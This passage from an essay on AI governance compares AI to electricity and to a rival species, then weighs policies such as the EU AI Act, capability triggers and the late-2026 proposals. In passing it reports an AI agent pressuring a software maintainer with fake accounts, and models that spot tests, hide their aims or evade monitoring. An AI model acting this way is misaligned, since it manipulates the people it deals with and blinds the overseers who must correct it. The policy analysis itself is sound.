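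Much of this resembles the spread of electricity. A firm that replaces its accountants with AI has the same sort of reason as a mill owner who replaced a steam engine with electric motors, and once it has reorganised it can't easily go back. But the result resembles Russell's gorilla problem, because people's survival would depend on a system they do not control. This is a structural risk on the largest scale, since it could happen without a rebellion or any AI that wants power.

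Factories still needed workers after electrification, and American industrial wages were much higher in the early 1920s than a decade earlier. People would lose their bargaining power only if AI replaced them in nearly all work instead of making them more productive. If hospitals and building sites still needed people, strikes would still be disruptive. The most extreme version of gradual disempowerment therefore depends on something close to strong AGI, though not on a sudden jump in ability.

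### Whether owners and voters would stop it

Someone would still own the machines. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on the paper, points out that if AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, and if they do, governments can tax them. Owners could also have AI invest for them, so they would not need to outthink it. On this view, the likelier danger is that a few people end up with nearly all the power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* estimates that everyone losing power despite AI being technically aligned is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

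This is a strong objection to the claim that all humans would lose control, but it gives little reassurance to people who own almost nothing. Owners also depend on the state to enforce their property rights. If human work has lost its value, people who live entirely on investments cannot replace stolen assets by working.

People can also keep formal control after they lose real control. Britain's tax office is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, although the King no longer decides what it collects or how the government spends it. An AI company's shareholders might one day be in a similar position. But British monarchs lost their power partly through violence. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and executed him in 1649, so this history fits a violent takeover at least as well as a gradual one.

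*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also argues that people can deal with a gradual problem as it appears, when they will understand it better and have more capable AI to help. That is often true, but governments have understood climate change for decades without solving it. With gradual disempowerment, people would also lose the means to act while they waited. In the strike example, workers who want a lasting guarantee of their rights should demand it while a strike still costs the government $6.7 billion.

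Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that gradual scenarios include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback that would slow things down. People organise, protest and fight over new technologies. They also act on what they expect, as when depositors who think a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Widespread fear of losing work could bring strikes, new political parties or bans long before AI could replace most workers. Jedlička uses the term *social singularity* for a social upheaval caused by the expectation of transformative technology.

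The British government's retreat over its exam algorithm in 2020 is a small example of such resistance, and it makes a smooth, unopposed decline look unlikely. The resistance could still fail, though. A frightened government might use AI to suppress it, and Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from AI to use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion. They suggest measuring AI's share of national output and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes. A steady rise in both despite public opposition would be a sign that the resistance was failing.

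### A country of geniuses and a wave of immigrants

Another popular comparison treats AI as a population. In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He meant millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. In January 2026, he asked what a national security adviser should make of 50 million such geniuses suddenly appearing somewhere in the world.

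The comparison is useful because it conveys number and speed, which the idea of a single brilliant machine leaves out. It also leads an official to ask what the newcomers intend, who might use them as an army, and what they would do to everyone else's jobs. But unlike a country that feeds and governs itself, a data centre relies on outsiders for chips and electricity and belongs to a company. A country's citizens also disagree with one another, which limits their leaders, while copies of one model may share the same faults. The word "geniuses" suggests people who are good at nearly everything, but the shopping agents in Microsoft's experiment tended to take the first offer even though they could write fluently in many languages. Amodei himself expected slow experiments and human laws to hold his geniuses back.

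The historian Yuval Noah Harari has compared AIs, including at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, to immigrants who need no visas and travel at the speed of light. He warned that they would take jobs, change the culture of the countries they entered, and perhaps be loyal to a foreign company or government. Kulveit and colleagues discuss nearly the same three areas, and the comparison makes their argument easier to imagine because immigrants can change a country without conquering it. It also raises the question of what legal status AIs should have.

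Comparing AI to immigrants misleads about who gains. Human immigrants spend their wages in local shops, pay taxes and raise children who may grow up to vote, so the country continues to depend on people. An AI's earnings go to its owner, who may live abroad. Immigrants also have rights and can quit a bad job, whereas a company can copy an AI a million times or withdraw it overnight. The comparison may also encourage hostility towards human immigrants, who have nothing to do with AI. And it suggests that governments should guard the border, although a local employer can bring in an AI worker by installing a software update. To limit the number of AI workers, a government would have to regulate those employers and their AI suppliers.

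## Preparing without knowing which analogy fits

Governments and laboratories must decide how to prepare before they know which analogy fits AI better. Someone who expects a second species would limit the development of the most capable systems, pay for alignment research and seek an international agreement, because a limit in one country might only move the danger to another. Someone who expects a technology like electricity would help firms and public services adopt AI, let each regulator write rules for its own sector, and build society's *resilience*, its ability to withstand and recover from failures and attacks.

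OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) describes nearly the same choice. The company wrote that if AI is a "normal technology", the usual tools of public policy should work. But if superintelligence arrives and spreads faster than anything before it, typical regulation may achieve little, and companies will have to work closely with several governments. OpenAI added that most of the measures for the first case would still be worth taking in the second.

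The two sets of recommendations conflict in places. For example, a government that wants small firms to adapt AI to local needs will welcome the release of a model's weights, but one that fears losing control will object because nobody can recall the weights once thousands of people have copied them.

### Resilience or restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands, such as licences for developers or bans on publishing weights. The argument in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay goes roughly like this:

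1. Knowledge of how to build a given kind of AI spreads and the cost falls, so restrictions become harder to enforce each year.
2. While the restrictions last, a few approved companies supply everyone, and a fault or break-in at one of them can affect the whole economy. Each company is a single point of failure.
3. Those companies gain power over their customers and over governments.
4. Outside researchers and defenders get less practice with the strongest systems, so society is less prepared when the restrictions eventually fail.

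They would rather strengthen whatever an attacker might target, for example by fixing insecure software.

A calculation shows when this argument works. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use AI to run their pharmacies, and each model has a 2% chance per year of a fault that closes every hospital using it. If all the hospitals share one model, they have a 2% chance per year of all closing at once. If they split equally among ten independent models, the chance that at least one model fails rises to about 18%, but each failure closes only 100 hospitals. Either way, an average of 20 hospitals close per year. Using ten models is much safer, though, because when 100 hospitals close, the other 900 can take their patients.

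If the fault let a model escape human control permanently, one failure would be a disaster however well the other models behaved, so using ten models would raise the chance of disaster from 2% to 18%. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore strong if AI failures stay local but weak if a single failure could be irreversible.

Resilience may also come too late. A hospital might need years to replace its old computers, while criminals could use a new model to attack them the day it is released. Defenders can use the same model to look for weaknesses, but finding a weakness is quicker than repairing it, and some medical equipment can't be updated at all. A short delay before release would give hospitals time to make repairs, so a temporary restriction can increase resilience if people use the time well.

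### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in 2024, mostly follows the electricity model. Governments have separate rules for wiring, appliances and power stations, which can do different kinds of harm. The Act likewise sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for.

| Risk tier | Example | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Scoring people by their social behaviour so as to treat them unfairly | Nobody may do it |
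| High | Ranking job applicants or marking exams | Providers must manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight |
| Limited | A customer-service chatbot | The company must tell people they are dealing with AI |
| Minimal | A spam filter | No special duties |

Under these tiers, a company would have few duties if it used a language model to suggest recipes, but it would have to meet the high-risk rules if it used the same model to rank job applicants.

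Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, support regulating the uses of AI. One model can screen tenants, write children's stories and draft legal documents, and each use raises different concerns. A rule for the model itself can't address most of those concerns, because it can refer only to what all the uses share, such as the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to harm. They also point out that evaluators can test a credit-scoring program against known outcomes, whereas a general-purpose model has no single task to test.

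This approach works less well for agents that choose their own steps. Nobody deployed Claude Mythos 5 to pressure a software maintainer with fake accounts, so a regulator who looked only at the intended use would have missed the danger.

The Act partly fills this gap with separate duties for companies that provide general-purpose models. They must document their models, publish a summary of the training content and have a policy for obeying copyright law. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider of such a model must also test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, mention problems of control and models that copy themselves. The law therefore follows the electricity analogy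 for most uses of AI but requires some precautions that make more sense under the species analogy.

The weakest part is the computing threshold. Xavier (2026) notes in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* that much recent progress has come from later stages of training and from letting models reason for longer. Someone could therefore make a model much more dangerous without greatly increasing the computing power used to train it. The European Commission can revise the threshold or designate a model below it, but only after noticing the problem.

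### A choice between three policies

Suppose a government has three options. It can *restrict* the most capable AI. It can *adapt only*, helping the economy adjust and dealing with problems as they appear. Or it can *adapt with prepared triggers*, doing the same but also passing laws now that will restrict AI automatically if tests find certain abilities. The table gives invented losses for each policy in three possible worlds, counting both the harm AI does and the benefits people miss because of the policy.

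| | Electricity-like world | Intermediate world | Species-like world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict | 30 | 35 | 40 |
| Adapt only | 5 | 60 | 100 |
| Adapt with prepared triggers | 10 | 20 | 55 |

Restriction leads to a loss of 30 even in the electricity-like world because people go without medicines and income that AI would have provided. In that world, the loss from prepared triggers is 5 higher than from adapting alone, since the government pays for tests and inspectors it turns out not to need. In the intermediate world, AI agents still depend on people but can do serious damage. A government with a law ready can respond in weeks rather than the years it may otherwise take. In the species-like world, triggers help but often come too late.

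One official considers only the two familiar analogies and gives the electricity-like world a probability of 92% and the species-like world 8%. A policy's expected loss is the sum of each possible loss times its probability. The expected loss is 0.92 × 5 + 0.08 × 100 = 12.6 for adapting alone and 0.92 × 10 + 0.08 × 55 = 13.6 for prepared triggers. A second official also gives the species-like world 8% but moves ten percentage points from the electricity-like world to the intermediate one.

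| Expected loss | First official (92%, 0%, 8%) | Second official (82%, 10%, 8%) |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict | 30.8 | 31.3 |
| Adapt only | **12.6** | 18.1 |
| Adapt with prepared triggers | 13.6 | **14.6** |

The first official should only adapt, and the second should prepare triggers. Since they are equally worried about a rival species, they disagree only because the first left out the middle case.

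The size of this effect depends on the numbers. The first official's choice was already close, since triggers would have been best even without an intermediate world if the probability of a species-like world were above 10%. At 8%, an intermediate world with a probability of just over 2% is enough to change the decision. But if adapting only would lose 25 in the intermediate world instead of 60, the second official would have no reason to prefer either policy.

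The triggers might also fail. Suppose the government then suffers the same losses as if it had only adapted, plus 5 for the wasted preparation. With the second official's probabilities, triggers are the better choice only if they work at least 59% of the time.

Restriction does badly here partly because the worst loss is only 100. If someone thinks the permanent loss of human control would be ten times as bad, every figure in the last column should be ten times as large. Without a middle case, restriction is then the best policy if the probability of the species-like world is above about 12%, compared with 57% under the original figures.

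Narayanan and Kapoor distrust this sort of calculation because they think estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy. That is a good reason not to rely on the exact totals, but a government doesn't need an exact probability for the intermediate world if anything above 2% leads to the same choice. It may be more useful to find out how much damage could occur in that world and whether the triggers would work.

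### Measures that help in several worlds

Some preparations are worth making whichever analogy turns out to be better.

| Measure | Benefit if AI resembles electricity | Benefit if AI resembles a species |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Engineers can fix faults that recur across companies | Officials learn early that systems are deceiving people or evading controls |
| Outside testing | Buyers can tell which products are reliable | Someone other than the developer looks for dangerous abilities |
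| Protection of critical systems | Criminals and ordinary faults cause fewer blackouts | An AI that escapes control can do less damage |

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill combines two of them. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the bill toughens security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extends them to data centres. Companies will have to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The government also put £500 million more into testing advanced AI, building defences that use AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The speed and nature of a November attack on the Department for Work and Pensions suggested that the attackers had used AI tools, which made these measures more urgent. Better protection would make the department safer whether the next attack came from a criminal, a foreign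 government or an AI acting on its own.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wants the law to require outside evaluators who work inside AI companies with nearly the same access as employees. These evaluators would resemble chemical plant inspectors under the electricity analogy, but under the species analogy they would be looking for hidden aims as well as faults. Hidden aims are much harder to find, especially in models that can detect when they are being tested. Britain's AI Security Institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

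These measures are therefore good first steps, but governments still have to choose between the analogies. The measures might be almost enough if AI were certain to be like electricity, but if it were likely to be like a rival species, a government that took only these steps would know about the danger and be unable to prevent it.

### Commitments triggered by capability

Xavier proposes a way for public bodies to prepare for AI progress to slow down, continue at its present rate or speed up. They would agree in advance which abilities, incidents or signs of misuse would automatically trigger stricter access rules, outside reviews, more human oversight or a suspension. Xavier would also sort uses of AI by whether people can reverse a mistake. After a warning sign, for example, a tax office might keep using AI to draft letters but stop it from freezing bank accounts. Nobody has yet tested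 the whole scheme in practice.

People with different forecasts can commit to restrictions that start only if a measurement reaches a set trigger. Someone who thinks AI is like electricity will expect the restrictions never to start and so to be little burden, while someone who fears a rival species will expect to need them soon. They can commit without settling that disagreement first, but they have to agree on what to measure and where to set the trigger.

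The trigger has to be set well below the dangerous level, because testing and responding take time. Suppose a model's ability to break into computers doubles every four months, its developer tests it every six months, and new restrictions take two months to start. A model that just misses the trigger in one test could improve for eight months before restrictions begin, long enough for its ability to quadruple. The trigger should therefore be no higher than a quarter of the dangerous level. If the developer tested every three months, the gap would be five months and the model would become about 2.4 times as capable, so the trigger could be at about 42% of the dangerous level. More frequent testing lets people use more capable AI before restrictions apply.

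Someone also has to decide whether the trigger has been reached, and a company judging its own product may lose billions by admitting that it has. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting AI companies regulate themselves, and notes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown. Even if Amodei is sincere, a future chief executive might not be, so an outside body should judge the tests and have the power to enforce the result.

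In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the United States to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI research. They wrote that society may need "the option to buy time" but that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone. Their request fits the policy of prepared triggers because they wanted the means to slow down rather than an immediate slowdown. One signatory argued for care by comparing AI with electricity, which shows that this policy can appeal to people who don't expect a rival species.

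### The proposals of late 2026

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government all announced plans for keeping advanced AI under control.

OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. *People must remain in control of the future*, by OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, presents these limits as a way to preserve human control while AI continues to improve. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. OpenAI did not say where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that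 broke the rules.

This proposal takes the species model seriously because it treats a large enough advantage over people as dangerous in itself, whereas nobody would limit how far a power station may exceed human strength. But OpenAI also assumes that people can make more capable systems safe one step at a time, which is closer to the intermediate case than to a fear that people could not recover from their first mistake.

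OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, the text-prediction score it had published earlier that month. Perplexity reflects better training methods as well as more computing power, which is why a METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz prefers it to a limit on computing power. But language models already predict text much better than people do, so a perplexity score can't show how far a model exceeds people at other tasks.

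On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's figures and offered to collaborate. He thinks the measure is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be, but he has three objections to basing a limit on it. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes them in detail.

OpenAI's models illustrate his objection that perplexity leaves out later training. GPT-4o and o1 predicted text almost equally well, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored only 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on perplexity could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

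Kaplan also thinks companies could easily cheat by changing their training to make a model's perplexity look worse without making the model weaker. A limit on the first stage of training would also push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of environments for this kind of training, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

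In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress a cap on perplexity would miss. Among reasoning models with public weights, ability at a fixed perplexity rose about 52% as fast as it did among the best such models (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, a cap could slow progress by at most about half. With a slowdown that large, the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index would still rise by about 7 points a year instead of 14. The true effect could be smaller, because companies that could no longer improve the first stage of training would put more effort into the later ones. Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to the leading companies.

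Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures are better because a company would find it harder to keep all of them low while building a dangerous system. Measuring evasion makes sense only if AI might act like an agent that hides what it is doing, so Kaplan's proposal also draws on the species analogy.

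Anthropic plans to slow down without stopping. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. On November 30, he announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei calls six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another.

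Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model in their own AI research. Anthropic has committed to waiting 14 days. The delay targets the feedback loop in *AI 2027*, so it would have little purpose if AI research were speeding up only as research on earlier technologies did. But he rejects a complete stop, because he thinks careful developers can make the risks very small and he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. His plan assumes something like the intermediate case, in which AI is dangerous but people can still learn to control it.

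The rule would delay superintelligence by far less than the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped slowing down might gain. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the rule in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. A 60-day wait after each new model delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. During each wait, researchers could still use the previous model, which was only slightly weaker.

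Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls Amodei's plan a step in the right direction but not nearly enough. The AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. This would probably require an international agreement, because the United States is not that far ahead of China. He wants American developers to pause research as soon as possible and try to negotiate one. If that failed, they would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. His position follows from the species model, in which a lead of a few months helps little if nobody knows how to control the AI.

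These estimates come from a model that assumes fast progress towards superintelligence, so someone who expects slow progress will find them less convincing. A delay can also be useful even if it hardly changes the date. If Anthropic used the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, that would help under any of the three models.

Amodei also wants any federal law to be a minimum that American states can exceed. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei thinks AI companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have obeyed the safety rules. Such liability would suit the electricity model well because courts can compensate people for local harm, though they could not compensate anyone after a permanent loss of human control.

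Britain's proposal is the broadest. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 countries to agree on a "Manchester Compact" when Britain leads the group in 2027. It would have four aims:

- AI does what people want, and people can notice when it goes wrong and step in;
- developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks;
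- AI serves science and medicine, and criminals and other bad actors can't get hold of it.

The first aim addresses the main worry of the species model. The other three would also suit a powerful but ordinary industry, such as aviation or nuclear power. The Compact therefore assumes no single model, which should help governments with different expectations agree. Burnham's advisers were uncertain too. In a transcript published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham quotes the AI Security Institute's warning that AI companies now use AI to build their next models. The institute called it "highly uncertain" how far this would go.

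Countries could sign the Compact without changing much, because the announcement sets no limit on capabilities and includes no test of whether people are still in control. If a government couldn't run its hospitals without AI, its ministers might still be able to give the system orders but not switch it off. The institute planned to publish details of new international standards for discussion. The Compact's value will depend largely on whether those standards include measurements that can trigger action.

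### Choosing what to build

People can also prepare by choosing what kind of AI to build. Developers partly decide whether AI has the properties that make it resemble a species, and they could leave some of those properties out. People had no such choice with electricity, because nobody could have made it want anything.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, made such a proposal in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He reads the letters AGI as autonomy, generality and intelligence, and argues that the greatest danger comes from combining high levels of all three. A self-driving car has a lot of autonomy but does only one job. A program that predicts protein shapes can far outperform people, but it is narrow and runs only when someone uses it. Aguirre would encourage powerful tools like these and prevent developers from building systems that rank high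 on all three properties. He proposes legal limits on the computing power used to train and run AI, and stricter liability for developers who combine the properties.

The proposal would have been easier to adopt a few years ago. The coding agents of 2026 already combine all three properties to some extent, so a strict version would remove products that companies now depend on. Autonomy is also easy to add. A programmer can turn a chatbot into a simple agent by giving it tools and repeatedly prompting it for the next step. A ban on the full combination would therefore have to limit the generality or intelligence of the underlying models, or control who can use them, which raises the disagreement about restriction again.

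The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed a different kind of tool, called "Scientist AI". It would be designed to understand the world without having goals in it. One part would generate theories to explain the evidence, and another would use them to answer questions, with probabilities that reflect its uncertainty. A city could ask what would happen if it closed a bridge, and the system would estimate the effect on traffic without favoring either outcome.

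Bengio also suggests using this system to supervise agents. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the action would cause serious harm and block the action if the chance was too high. The acceptable chance would have to be very low. If an agent took 10,000 actions a day and each had a one-in-a-million chance of causing serious harm, one would cause serious harm about every 100 days on average. The estimates would also have to be accurate for plans that no one had tried before, where forecasting is hardest. Another problem is that someone could ask Scientist AI which action would make the most money and carry out its answers automatically. The combination would behave much like an agent, even though Scientist AI itself had no goals.

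The usual objection to both proposals is competition. Customers have preferred agents to the limited services that Drexler expected, so a company that sold only tools would lose business. A country that banned agents might also fall behind one that allowed them. Tool-only AI would therefore need rules covering all the leading companies and probably an agreement between the United States and China.

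This objection is weaker in a species-like world than in an intermediate one. If two governments were sure that an AGI agent would escape whoever built it, each would have its own reason not to race to build it. Competition is more dangerous when leaders think they could probably control the agent and profit from it. Suppose a government would gain 10 from a controllable agent and lose 100 if it lost control. Ignoring what its rival might do, it would expect to benefit from building the agent only if the chance of losing control was below about 9%. A government that estimated the chance at 5% would want to go ahead, and one that estimated it at 20% would want to stop, even if both cared equally about safety. Joint tests that brought their estimates closer together could therefore make an agreement easier to reach.
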